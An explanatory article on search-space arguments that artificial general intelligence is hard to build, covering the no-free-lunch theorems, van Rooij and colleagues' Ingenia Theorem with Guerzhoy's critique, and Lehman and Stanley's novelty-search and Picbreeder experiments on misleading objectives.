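# Search-space arguments for the difficulty of artificial general intelligence

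## The argument and its premises

Search-space arguments are a family of arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hard to build. They treat AI research as a search through all the systems people could build for one that has general intelligence. Their premises are that there are very many possible designs, that few of them work, and that apparent progress often does not lead to a working one. Some proponents conclude that AGI is out of reach in practice, others only that nobody can tell when it will come. Critics answer that the same reasoning would rule out things that already exist, such as working proteins and programs that recognise photographs.

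AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. The definition follows Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a forecasting study for a philanthropic funder. A footnote in the full study, Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, extends the definition to a collection of narrower systems working together, which makes it easier to meet. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, likens the term to a Rorschach test and settles on AGI as an artificial scientist. Whether working designs are rare can therefore depend on the definition.

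The rest of the vocabulary comes mostly from optimisation, the study of how to find the best of many options. An architecture is the overall design of an AI system: its parts, how they connect and how it learns. The search space is the set of all candidates that a search can select, and the objective is the score that the search is meant to raise. If each candidate is a point on a landscape and its score is the height, a search that only steps uphill stops at a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves, even if there is higher ground elsewhere.

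A whole field can pursue a dead end, a line of research that improves for a time but cannot reach the goal, however far anyone extends it. Researchers may find it hard to tell a dead end from a line of research that will succeed, since both produce near-successes, results that look close to the goal whether or not they are. A forecaster who distrusts near-successes can instead use a base rate, which is how often things of a given kind have happened. An example is the share of ambitious technologies that arrived within fifty years of the first serious attempt.

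### Four premises

Set out in full, the argument needs four premises, though its proponents often state only one or two.

1. Size: candidate designs are very many.
2. Rarity: working designs are a tiny share of them.
3. Guidance: signs of progress do not reliably point towards the working designs.
4. Budget: the number of trials that anyone can afford is limited.

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, gave a full version of the argument that the search space is very large. (His "general AI" means roughly AI at least as smart as humans, with no condition on cost.) He listed nearly sixty building blocks that such a system might need, from attention mechanisms to planning algorithms, and called the list very partial. Choosing only whether to include each of 58 blocks gives 2^58 combinations, or nearly 3 × 10^17, without counting the variants of each block. Clune also explained that engineers cannot choose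 the blocks one at a time, because a block may work well with some blocks and badly with others. The notable attempts he cited combined around six to thirteen blocks, while a general AI might need dozens or hundreds. Clune was not pessimistic, and he proposed having machines do more of the search.

Those who rely on the rarity premise offer less support for it than one might expect. *A Heuristic Search Algorithm Using the Stability of Learning Algorithms* (2017), a little-known preprint, argues that natural selection has brought the brain close to an optimum, so an AGI will need a structure of about the same complexity. On this view, building one means searching for a near-optimal solution in a vast space with very little prior knowledge. Both steps are open to question. The solution that one lineage reached is weak evidence of how many others exist, and AGI as defined above only has to match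 people, so it need not be near any optimum.

Factoring lacks the difficulty described by the guidance premise. A program looking for the factors of a large number can check its candidates by multiplying them together. General intelligence has no such check, or at least none so simple, according to *The AGINAO Self-Programming Engine* (2018), another obscure preprint. Researchers instead use stand-ins such as games, exams and benchmarks. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022), which uses AGI more loosely for systems that match or exceed humans in an ever wider range of tasks, argues that no computation can measure how general a system is, because there are infinitely many possible computable tasks. If so, every stand-in is partial. But a partial score need not mislead. A school exam tests a small part of what pupils know and still ranks them fairly well. The premise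 requires the stronger claim that scores can keep rising while AGI comes no closer.

The AGINAO preprint also notes that universal search, which works through possible programs systematically, takes exponential time. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of candidates. A search that finishes in a practical amount of time must skip nearly all of them, and whether it can do so without missing useful programs again depends on guidance.

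### A worked example

Suppose a system has 100 parts, with 10 options for each. There are then 10^100 possible designs, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. If only one design is best, a blind search will on average go through half of them before finding the best one.

Now suppose that each part has one right option, which doesn't depend on the choices made for the other parts, and that each right choice raises the score by one point. A search can then start with any design, try all 10 options for the first part, keep the one that scores highest, and do the same for each remaining part. This finds the best design in 100 × 10 = 1,000 trials, even though the space contains 10^100 designs.

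This result depends largely on the parts being independent. If the parts come in blocks of five, and the score rises only when all five choices in a block are right, each block takes up to 10^5 trials and the 20 blocks together take up to 2 million. With blocks of ten, the total rises to 100 billion. With a single block of 100, the search is blind again. In these terms, Clune's point that modules suit some partners and not others is a claim that the blocks are large.

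A score that leads a search away from the right design is worse than a flat one. Suppose each wrong choice earns one point, and the design with all 100 choices right earns 101. The right design still has the highest score, but a search that changes one part at a time will replace right choices with wrong ones until all 100 are wrong. It then has 100 points and is stuck at a local optimum, because correcting any single part lowers the score. Computer scientists call such a score a deceptive objective and have designed experiments around it.

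The example has a single best design, whereas many different designs might qualify as AGI. If a share *f* of all designs works, blind search needs about 1/*f* trials on average, and the chance of at least one success in *N* independent trials is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. Both results depend on the share of designs that work, not on the total number of designs. If 10^94 of the 10^100 designs worked, or one in a million, a million blind trials would have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

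The remaining factor is how long each trial takes. The 2 million trials for blocks of five take 23 days at one trial a second, but 38,000 years at one a week. Even the easy version, with 1,000 trials, takes 19 years at one a week.

The size of the search space alone proves little. In the blog essay *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares arguments from size to the creationist claim that evolution could never find a working protein among so many useless ones. Gyges notes that the proteins behind red and green colour vision are about 96% similar, so evolution could reach one from the other without starting over, and concludes that a landscape's size does not matter if it is smooth enough to climb. This is right about size, but a smooth landscape can still lead a search to the wrong design, as it does when wrong choices are rewarded. The protein example also cannot show whether the landscape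 between present systems and AGI is smooth, which is an empirical question. Settling the dispute requires knowing how common working designs are, how well the search is guided and how many trials people can run.

### Two searches, one inside the other

Discussions of "the search for AGI" conflate two searches. One is training, which is a search over a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. An algorithm adjusts them in small steps, each chosen to reduce the network's error on its training data. The other is researchers' search over methods, including architectures, learning algorithms, data and tasks. A whole training run, with its millions of steps, may count as one trial in the search over methods.

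In a search over parameters, the odds of a random draw can be a very poor predictor of what a guided search will reach. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance of hitting on a trained network by drawing its parameters at random. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the chance of landing on a near-identical version is put at about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), which is a one followed by 360 million zeros, yet training still got there. The figure does not measure how rare good settings are, because it covers one neighbourhood of one network, and very different settings might also work. The method also tends to underestimate the size of the neighbourhood.

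Scherlis and Belrose favour the explanation that training works well because the architecture makes more of the possible parameter settings produce simple functions. Training is therefore likelier to end in a simple function, and simple functions tend to carry over to new data. This is a case of inductive bias, the built-in preferences that make a learning system find some patterns more easily than others. If Scherlis and Belrose are right, the search over parameters goes well partly because researchers had already found a good architecture. The success of that search is then weak evidence that the search over methods is easy, since researchers have no formula for working out which small change to a given method would bring it nearer to AGI.

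Researchers also choose the training task, and forecasters disagree about how many tasks would lead to general intelligence. Under the "easy paths" hypothesis, many tasks would strongly reward general intelligence, and a system could reach it through small improvements. Under the "hard paths" hypothesis, such tasks are rare. Chess was once considered a hallmark of intelligence, yet programs trained on it became good at chess and little else. The hard paths hypothesis can be true even if a general intelligence would earn the top score, provided that the changes that improve the score fastest from the starting point lead to a narrower system.

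Nobody has a full list of the candidate methods, which also complicates the search. *When AI Designs AI* (2026), a study of methods that AI agents devised, distinguishes three approaches: tuning an existing design, recombining known components, and going outside the known space. Most of the agents' methods were recombinations, including most of those that matched or beat the best human ones, and going outside the known space was the hardest approach to pursue reliably. This is encouraging if AGI is some recombination of components that researchers already have, but if it needs a component that nobody has thought of, no search among the known ones will find it, however well guided.

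### Three conclusions

The strongest conclusion is that AGI is infeasible. Van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, claim to have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". An intractable problem can be solved in principle, but the resources required grow too fast with its size. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof concerns learning from almost arbitrary data, whereas human behaviour is highly structured. By the same reasoning, he argues, learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, would also be intractable, yet neural networks have learnt to do it. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is feasible. His objection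 concerns what a proof of infeasibility would have to show, which is that guided search fails on the data humans actually produce, for every method that could be run in practice.

A weaker conclusion is that AGI is far off. Clune's list can suggest this, since he asks how long it will take to find the right variant of each block and how many blocks are still missing. But a large number of trials implies a distant date only if we assume something about the pace of trials. Suppose success takes a million trials and researchers run a thousand a year. At a steady pace they need a thousand years, but if the yearly number of trials doubles every year, they need ten. Davidson starts from a first-trial probability instead of counting designs. Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, describes this probability as roughly how easy AGI seemed before anyone had tried and failed.

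An essay discussed in *against agi timelines*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues from the history of technology that nobody can foresee when artificial general intelligence will arrive. A participant in the thread replied that there is no default forecast to fall back on, and that the arguments for long waits are as sketchy as those for short ones. This is a good reply to anyone who holds both that the date is unforeseeable and that it is remote, since someone who cannot foresee the date should not be confident that it is far off. How much this uncertainty matters depends on how fast the search speeds up. If the search takes a billion trials instead of a million, searchers who run a steady thousand trials a year wait a million years instead of a thousand, while those who start at that rate and double it every year wait about twenty years instead of ten.

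### Which evidence bears on which premise

Counting the possible designs is enough to establish how large the search space is, and the critics do not dispute its size. The direct way to test how rare working designs are is to draw designs at random and see how many work. The evolution of intelligence is less direct evidence about rarity, because natural selection guided the search. It is also relevant to the budget of trials, because evolution ran far more of them than any laboratory can.

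The evidence about guidance is the most varied. Theorems can establish that no method does well on every conceivable problem, but they leave open whether building AGI is one of the bad cases. In experiments with misleading scores, the experimenter knows where the goal is and can see how the search goes wrong. Nobody knows where the goal is in AI research, so researchers have to look to the history of the field. That history includes examples of what critics call the first-step fallacy, the mistake of treating an early success as the start of continuous progress toward the goal. Tests of current systems on unfamiliar tasks help to show whether their rising scores reflect generality or something narrower.

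The relevant evidence about the search budget is growth in computing power and the performance of AI systems that carry out part of the search themselves. Base rates and the record of past forecasts bear directly on the conclusions about dates. They don't depend on any of the four premises, so a forecaster can use them without any view about what the search space looks like.

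## What mathematical results show about the search

### The no-free-lunch theorems

If a searcher knows nothing about a problem, no search method is better than any other. David Wolpert proved this for learning, and he and William Macready proved a version for search. These results are called the no-free-lunch theorems.

Suppose there are three inputs and an unknown rule that gives each of them a yes or a no. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. A learner sees that the first two inputs both get a yes and has to guess the third. Only two of the eight rules fit what it has seen, yes-yes-yes and yes-yes-no. If all eight were equally likely at the start, these two are equally likely now, so the learner will be right half the time whether it bets on the pattern continuing, bets on it breaking, or tosses a coin.

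The same thing happens if the task is to find, in as few trials as possible, an input that gets a yes. Half of the eight rules give a yes to whichever input the searcher tries first. If the answer is no, half of the remaining rules give a yes to whichever input comes next. The order of the trials makes no difference, even if it depends on earlier results, because the result for one input carries no information about the others. On a large landscape of this kind, the height of a point gives no information about the height of the points next to it, so going uphill works no better than choosing points at random. The guidance premise, that signs of progress do not reliably point towards working designs, then holds automatically.

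All of this depends on the assumption that every rule is equally likely, which is a very strong claim about the world rather than a neutral way to express ignorance. Suppose a rule gives a yes or no for each possible set of answers to 20 yes/no questions. There are 2^20 possible inputs, a little over a million, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. Fewer than 2^1,000 programs are shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one rule in 2^1,047,576 has a Kolmogorov complexity below 1,000 bits. If all rules are equally likely, the actual rule is practically certain to be a table of about a million unrelated answers, which nobody could learn except by memorising it.

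Most of the things people want to predict have structure, and Micah Goldblum and co-authors have made this argument in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Guerzhoy gives the examples of photographs of natural scenes, which have a hierarchical structure, and records of chess games, in which the moves obey the rules of chess. A learner that favours simple rules can beat chance on data of this kind. As a result, it does worse than chance on other rules, but it may never encounter them.

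Such a preference is called an inductive bias, and it is the usual answer to arguments that treat learning as blind search. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small pattern detectors all over an image, which builds in the assumption that an edge or an ear looks much the same wherever it appears. Guerzhoy notes that researchers believe this is why such networks are particularly easy to train on natural images.

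But somebody has to find the right bias. A good model exists for any particular computable function, if only because the answers could be built into it, but that doesn't help anyone find one. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a good inductive bias for training AGI, though he knows of no proof that finding one is impossible. Structure in the data can therefore make the search over a network's parameters easy while the search over methods stays hard. The no-free-lunch theorems can't settle how hard the search over methods is, since they apply only if researchers can learn nothing from past results about which methods to try next. Whether they can is a question about our particular universe, much like the philosophical question of whether the past is any guide to the future. Guerzhoy argues that anyone who claims learning must fail in some domain needs evidence about our universe.

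### The Ingenia Theorem

The no-free-lunch theorems are about averages over all problems. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij and colleagues claim a result about one problem, learning from data to behave as people do. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to train a human-like AI under ideal conditions, and call this task AI-by-Learning.

The data are pairs (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* is something a person did in it. Both are strings of zeros and ones. A situation is *n* bits long, and *n* serves as the measure of how complex situations are. The pairs come from a distribution *D*, which fixes how often each one turns up. Out of the set *B* of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set that people might show in situation *s*. Ingenia can draw samples from *D* and must produce a program, no more than *K* bits long, for an algorithm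 *A* that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that *A* responds to a randomly drawn situation as a person might. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which *A* has to beat it. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours would pass as human, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. With a margin of 1/*n*² and situations of 100 bits, a success rate of 25.01% would be enough. Ingenia only has to produce such a program with probability δ(*n*), which may shrink in the same way.

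The proof also needs a second problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe as somewhat unnatural. Here the data are pairs (*x*, *y*) in which *x* has *n* bits and *y* has only one. The solver receives samples, a number *k*, and a promise that one of two cases holds:

1. Some efficient program of at most *k* bits always gives the right *y*.
2. No program of at most *k* bits gives the right *y* with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−δ)), where δ is now a constant between 0 and 1.

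The solver must determine which case holds. In the second case, the possible edge over coin-tossing is tiny. If δ is one half, the edge is at most about a tenth of a percentage point when *n* is 100, and one in 2^100 when *n* is 10,000.

Telling perfection from coin-tossing is harder than one would expect. Coded messages give some idea why, since a short program and a key can produce text that looks random to anyone without the key. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. A fast method for it would therefore give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, including many for which people have sought one for decades without success. "Fast" here means in polynomial time, so that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems,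 but nobody has proved it, and this argument's claim of intractability depends on that belief.

Van Rooij and colleagues connect the two problems by a reduction, a method for turning a solution to one into a solution to the other.

1. Assume that some learning method *M* solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to *M* as if they were human data, with *x* as the situation, *y* as the behaviour, and *K* equal to *k*.
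3. Test the program that *M* produces on fresh samples, and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, though only polynomially many, and keep the program that scores best.
5. If that program beats chance by a non-negligible margin, answer that the first case holds. Otherwise answer that the second does.

In the first case, a good program exists, and each run of *M* finds one that is good enough with probability at least δ(*n*). If that probability is 1 in 100, the chance that a thousand runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. In the second case, no program of the permitted size can beat chance by enough to notice, whatever *M* does. The recipe therefore almost always gives the right answer in both cases, and it runs in polynomial time. Hirahara's result rules out such a recipe, so *M* cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

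Van Rooij and colleagues stress how much they concede to their hypothetical engineer, Ingenia. She can sample without bias, and her data contain no errors or irrelevant detail. She may use any method, including ones not yet invented. The program only has to do slightly better than chance, and only slightly more often than never, and Ingenia knows in advance that such a program exists. Real engineers work with text scraped from the internet and don't know whether such a program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty, so the real problem can only be harder.

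They also apply the theorem to single capacities such as language and reasoning, because each must cope with an unlimited range of situations. They argue that building the capacities one by one and then joining them would not help, because if engineers could do both steps efficiently, they could also build the whole efficiently, which the theorem rules out.

Van Rooij and colleagues then turn to the claim that AGI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who says the search for human-like AI is bound to succeed in practice needs a tractable procedure that provably finds such a system if one exists. If the theorem is right, there is no such procedure. This is a fair reply to someone who guarantees success. But a forecaster who gives AGI an 80% chance within twenty years offers no guarantee, and engineers often build things without first proving that their method will work.

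Van Rooij and colleagues go further and say that an AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. The lack of a guarantee doesn't support a claim that strong, which would need the theorem to be about human behaviour in particular.

### Two meanings of one symbol

Guerzhoy argues that the theorem is not about human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning with *D* as the distribution of what people do in various situations, but in step 2 of the reduction, *D* is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. The only restriction is that a computer must be able to generate samples from it efficiently. A method might learn very well from human data but fail on these other distributions. Step 2 would then fail, and the contradiction would not arise.

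The proof does hold if *M* has to succeed for every distribution, as van Rooij and colleagues require in their appendix. But then the problem they call "AI-by-Learning" is the general problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples, so the name is misleading. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning that some of these functions cannot be learned efficiently.

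Guerzhoy's comparison with ImageNet works because nothing in the proof's mathematics is specific to people. He points out that, for the same reason, the proof would imply that it is intractable to learn to sort images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, a task that takes a few lines of code.

The theorem is also hard to reconcile with the performance of language models. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. Yet writing is part of human behaviour, and language models predict the next word of human texts far more often than chance would allow. When a system looks human-like, van Rooij and colleagues reply that its users haven't tested it critically enough. That is sometimes true, but it can't explain every case unless the theorem has already been shown to apply to human data.

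A defender could say that ImageNet and next-word prediction are narrow tasks, while the theorem is about general intelligence. *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a later article by van Rooij and Guest, hints at this defence in a footnote, which allows that AI systems may mimic human performance on well-circumscribed tasks. But the formal problem has no term for generality. The number *n* measures the length of a situation's description and does not measure how many kinds of situation there are. A defender could also point out that ImageNet photographs have a fixed size, so a theorem about what happens as *n* grows doesn't apply to them. That is correct, but people can also take in only a limited amount of information, so the same defence would exempt the situations they actually face.

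Van Rooij and Guest treat the theorem as established, without addressing Guerzhoy's objection, and add that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. In their preprint, they write that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition reliably, which they soften to "cannot realistically" in the published version. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of computational limit they invoke, uses the theorem as an example of a purported proof whose flaws become visible once someone states it formally. It cites Guerzhoy on this point, so it may not be an independent verdict, but the gap in the reduction is easy to check and appears to be real.

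One way to repair the proof would be to show that human behaviour is close to arbitrary. Guerzhoy thinks such a result would be very interesting, but there is little reason to expect it. For example, the condition in the proof allows distributions in which people mostly produce ungrammatical strings.

Another way would be to find some part of human behaviour that no fast method can learn. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms, such as the cryptographic hash functions that programmers use to protect passwords, scramble their input so thoroughly that a learner given only inputs and outputs cannot predict the next output. However, people have small working memories and would do such a calculation with pen and paper. If the training data include what they wrote down, the learner has the intermediate steps and the task may be much easier. If the data leave it out, the task may be impossible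 for a human onlooker too, just as nobody can predict a message encrypted with a secret random key used only once. Many of the complicated algorithms that people carry out also exist as published code, which could be in the learner's training data.

Even after a successful repair, behaving like a person would still be different from doing a task as well as a person, and AGI, as defined at the start, requires only the latter. For example, a program can play excellent chess without being able to reproduce a beginner's blunders.

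The lower-bound claim fails along with the reduction. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier in several respects, by assuming clean data and setting a low standard for success. But they also replaced human data with the worst data a computer could efficiently generate, which may have made the task much harder. They have not shown that the resulting task is at most as hard as the real one.

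### Too good to be true

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, argues for a similar conclusion by analogy, without claiming to prove it. Its author sees a significant probability that building AGI from scratch is intractable. Several theorems in logic and computer science rule out a single method for solving every problem of some broad kind. For instance, no program that always finishes can tell, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. The author likens AGI to such a method, calling it a "magic wand" because people could hand all their problems over to it, so an efficient way to design one seems too good to be true.

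The author adds a more technical argument from Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of predicting data by weighing up every program that could have produced them. No computer can carry it out in full. It becomes computable if each program may run for only *T* steps, but the time required is then proportional to *T* × 2^*T*, which is already more than 10^32 when *T* is 100. The author then describes AGI design as the optimisation problem of finding the program that scores highest on some formal measure of intelligence, and conjectures that the difficulty grows exponentially with the program's length. An obvious problem for this conjecture is that evolution produced human intelligence, which the author attributes to extraordinary luck.

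One reader of *Computation complexity of AGI design* objected that the same arguments seemed to apply to chess programs and object recognition, which already work. The author answered that narrow programs aren't "magic wands", meaning methods that solve all problems of a certain kind. That is fair, but although the theorems rule out such methods, AGI doesn't need one. It only has to match people, who solve only some of these problems.

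Another reader objected that AI researchers want any program that is good enough, whereas the argument is about how hard it is to find the best or shortest one. The difference matters because finding the best chess move can be hopeless in positions where finding a move good enough to win is easy. The author had already granted that researchers don't necessarily need the best program of a given length, but still had the impression that AGI design is hard in some rigorous sense. The post does not derive this impression from any theorem.

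One participant said that AIXI(*tl*), a theoretical agent whose programs have a limited length and running time, is provably at least as good at general problem solving as any other agent within the same limits. A second participant replied that this is close to a tautology, because the proof defines general problem solving as solving problems the agent knows nothing about beforehand. If every candidate is equally likely to be the solution, and a failed candidate gives no information about where to look next, the agent can only try candidates one after another.

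Real problems almost always have shortcuts. Even in cryptography, where people try to create problems without them, most problems can be solved faster than by brute force. An agent with some built-in knowledge of how the physical world works would therefore do better than AIXI(*tl*) on the problems it is likely to face. The first participant denied that AIXI(*tl*) is a brute-force search, and the two never agreed on this.

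The reply about unstructured spaces addresses the claim about AIXI(*tl*), but it also weakens the magic-wand argument, because both concern a solver for every conceivable kind of problem. It does less to weaken the conjecture that design time grows exponentially, because the problems an AGI has to solve could be highly structured even if the space of AGI designs has very little structure.

### Worst cases, actual cases and actual sizes

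The complexity theorems used in these arguments are mostly about worst cases. A problem is intractable in this sense if no method is fast on every instance of it, where an instance is one particular question of that type. Guerzhoy uses the example of SAT, in which the solver gets a list of conditions on yes/no variables, such as "*x* is yes, or *y* is no, or *z* is yes", and has to decide whether any assignment of values meets all of them. No known method is fast on every such list.

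Suppose a list has at most two variables in each condition. From "*x* is yes or *y* is yes" it follows that if *x* is no, *y* must be yes. That may force the value of a third variable, and a computer can solve the whole list quickly by following these chains. With 1,000 variables there are still 2^1,000 combinations, as many as in the hard version. It would be a mistake to give up on this list because SAT is intractable. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and colleagues make the same mistake when they infer that human behaviour is hard to learn because some distribution is. However, nobody has shown that human behaviour is an easy instance.

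Whether a problem is hard in practice also depends on the size of the instance. A reader of *Computation complexity of AGI design* observed that an intractable problem can still be easy in all but extremely large cases, and the post's author agreed that this might be true of human-level AGI. For example, a method that needs 2^(*n*/100) steps is exponential, but for *n* = 3,000 it takes only about a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can complete in seconds. A method that needs *n*^10 steps counts as tractable, but for the same *n* it takes about 6 × 10^34. The theorems describe how the number of steps grows but leave out the constants that help determine whether a computation is feasible.

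Worst-case results are especially useful for refuting claims of universality. If a company claimed that its method could learn any pattern a computer can generate, given a reasonable amount of data and time, the theorems would be enough to refute it, on the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions. They also refute the idea that more computing power is bound to solve any problem. When solving time grows exponentially with problem size, doubling a computer's speed may add only one bit to the size it can handle.

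To put a bound on the search for AGI, a sceptic would need a precise mathematical definition of the target and a proof that this target is itself hard at the sizes that occur in practice. The proof would also have to cover every inductive bias that researchers could build into a system, including those that suit human data unusually well. An optimist would need the same definition to prove that the search will succeed, and nobody has one for human-like behaviour.

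## Experiments on searches misled by signs of progress

No theorem establishes whether signs of progress in AI research point towards AGI, but experiments on small problems can show how a search behaves when it follows a deceptive objective, a score that leads it away from the goal.

### A robot in a maze

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) simulated a robot that has to drive through a maze. Six sensors measure how far away the walls are, and four more detect the direction of the goal. A small neural network turns these readings into commands for steering and speed. The search is for a network that gets the robot within five units of the goal before time runs out.

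The search method was NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with a population of very small networks, makes randomly altered copies of those that score highest, and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection. The score was *b* − *d*, where *d* is the straight-line distance from the robot's stopping point to the goal, and *b* is a constant that keeps the score positive.

The harder of two mazes has cul-de-sacs that lead towards the goal and end at a wall. A robot that drives into one scores fairly well. The route that works leads away from the goal at first, so a robot that gets only partway along it scores worse than one stuck in a cul-de-sac. NEAT therefore keeps copying the networks whose robots get stuck.

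When Lehman and Stanley scored robots by their distance to the goal, only 3 of 40 runs solved the harder maze (a later passage of the paper gives the number as four). Random scores did about as well, with 4 of 40 runs solving it. In the easier maze, all 40 runs succeeded with the distance score, compared with 21 with random scores. The usefulness of the distance score therefore depends on the maze, and the formula for the score doesn't show which kind of maze the robot is in.

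### Novelty search

The alternative they tested, novelty search, uses the distance to the goal only to check whether a robot has arrived.

1. Run every network in the population and record its behaviour, which in the maze means the place where the robot stops.
2. Compare each behaviour with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier behaviours.
3. Give each network a novelty score, which is high if few other robots have stopped nearby.
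4. Add the most novel behaviours to the archive.
5. Make altered copies of the networks with the highest novelty scores, and repeat until a robot reaches the goal.

The novelty of a behaviour *x* is its average distance from the *k* behaviours most similar to it:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + dist(*x*, μ₂) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)].

Here μ₁ is the nearest behaviour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. In the maze, "dist" is the squared distance between two stopping places.

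Suppose that *k* is 3 and that the goal is at (10, 1), behind a wall. Earlier robots have stopped at (0, 0), (8, 0), (8, 1) and (9, 0), and the last three of these are in a cul-de-sac. Robot A now stops at (9, 1), also in the cul-de-sac and 1 unit from the goal, while robot B stops at (2, 6), about 9.4 units from the goal. The squared distances from A to its three nearest neighbours are 1, 1 and 2, so its novelty, the mean of these, is about 1.3. For B they are 40, 61 and 72, so its novelty is about 57.7. Novelty search therefore favours B, even though A has the better distance score. Once a few more robots have stopped around (2, 6), stopping there earns as low a novelty score as stopping in the cul-de-sac, and the search spreads elsewhere.

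Novelty search solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs, after testing about 35,000 networks on average. In the easier maze, it was about three times as fast as the search that used the distance score. In another experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved networks to control a simulated two-legged robot. Novelty search produced robots that walked 4.0 metres in 15 seconds on average, compared with 2.9 metres when robots were scored on the distance they walked.

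The maze's design explains much of this result. A huge number of different networks stop the robot in the same corner, and they all count as one behaviour. The maze's outer walls limit the places where a robot can stop, so to stop somewhere new, it soon has to be good at avoiding walls.

Lehman and Stanley tested this explanation by removing two walls so that the robot could drive out into empty space, where it could always reach a new place to stop without any skill. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Search guided by the distance score solved it in 2 of 100, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

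A larger search space apparently did not hurt novelty search. In the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley also described each robot's behaviour by 200 positions along its path instead of one. This made the number of possible behaviours vastly larger, but novelty search did about as well as before. Novelty search does need a space in which doing something new tends to require doing something useful. The space of possible AI systems probably isn't like that, since anyone can write an endless supply of new programs that do nothing of interest. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than aiming at a goal.

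### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. It showed a user 15 images, the user chose one or more as parents, and the NEAT algorithm produced the next 15. A small neural network drew each image by turning the coordinates of every point into a colour or a shade of grey. Secretan, Beato and colleagues stress in *Picbreeder* that users could continue breeding from other people's images. Stanley counted over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 images in seven years in *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

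One of the best-known images is a skull. Its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who selected them were not trying to breed a skull. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether a search aimed at such an image could find it again. They took six images from the site and ran the same software, but a computer replaced the user and selected the images that most closely matched the target, point by point. They ran the search 20 times for each target, with up to 30,000 generations per run.

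| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The line of descent that led to the skull involved about 1,100 images, at 15 per generation. Each failed attempt to re-evolve it went through 4.5 million.

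Woolley and Stanley argue that the search would have done worse if the computer had been better at comparing images. For about seven generations, the ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so an accurate measure of resemblance would have eliminated them even faster.

They also ran a check that bears on the difference between training a network and searching for a method. When they supplied the right network structure for the simple pattern, so that the search only had to adjust five connection strengths, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, in 353 generations on average. The pattern was very simple, but this is at least an example of a score that was a good guide for the inner search, over connection strengths, and a much poorer one when an outer search had to find the structure as well.

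The weak point of the experiment is that Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after people had found them. Failing to find them again is unsurprising, just as a second deal of cards is very unlikely to repeat the first hand. Picbreeder's users often found some recognisable image, but they found this skull once, and Woolley and Stanley say that a person who set out to breed it again from scratch would be virtually certain to fail. Browsing is therefore no better than aiming if the target is one particular picture. AGI is a broader target, since any design that can do the tasks would count, but people have still set it in advance. Picbreeder's users also guided the search themselves, because they could tell a promising shape from a blob.

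### The step to research

Stanley and Lehman drew a general lesson from this work in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. The stepping stones to an ambitious goal, meaning the earlier discoveries that make it possible, usually don't resemble it, so anyone who keeps only what looks close to the goal will discard them. *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a forum post, repeats their example of the vacuum tube. The first computers depended on vacuum tubes, which came out of research on electricity and radio waves, but somebody who set out to build a computer a thousand years ago would not have started with them. Lehman and Stanley argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps to direct a search.

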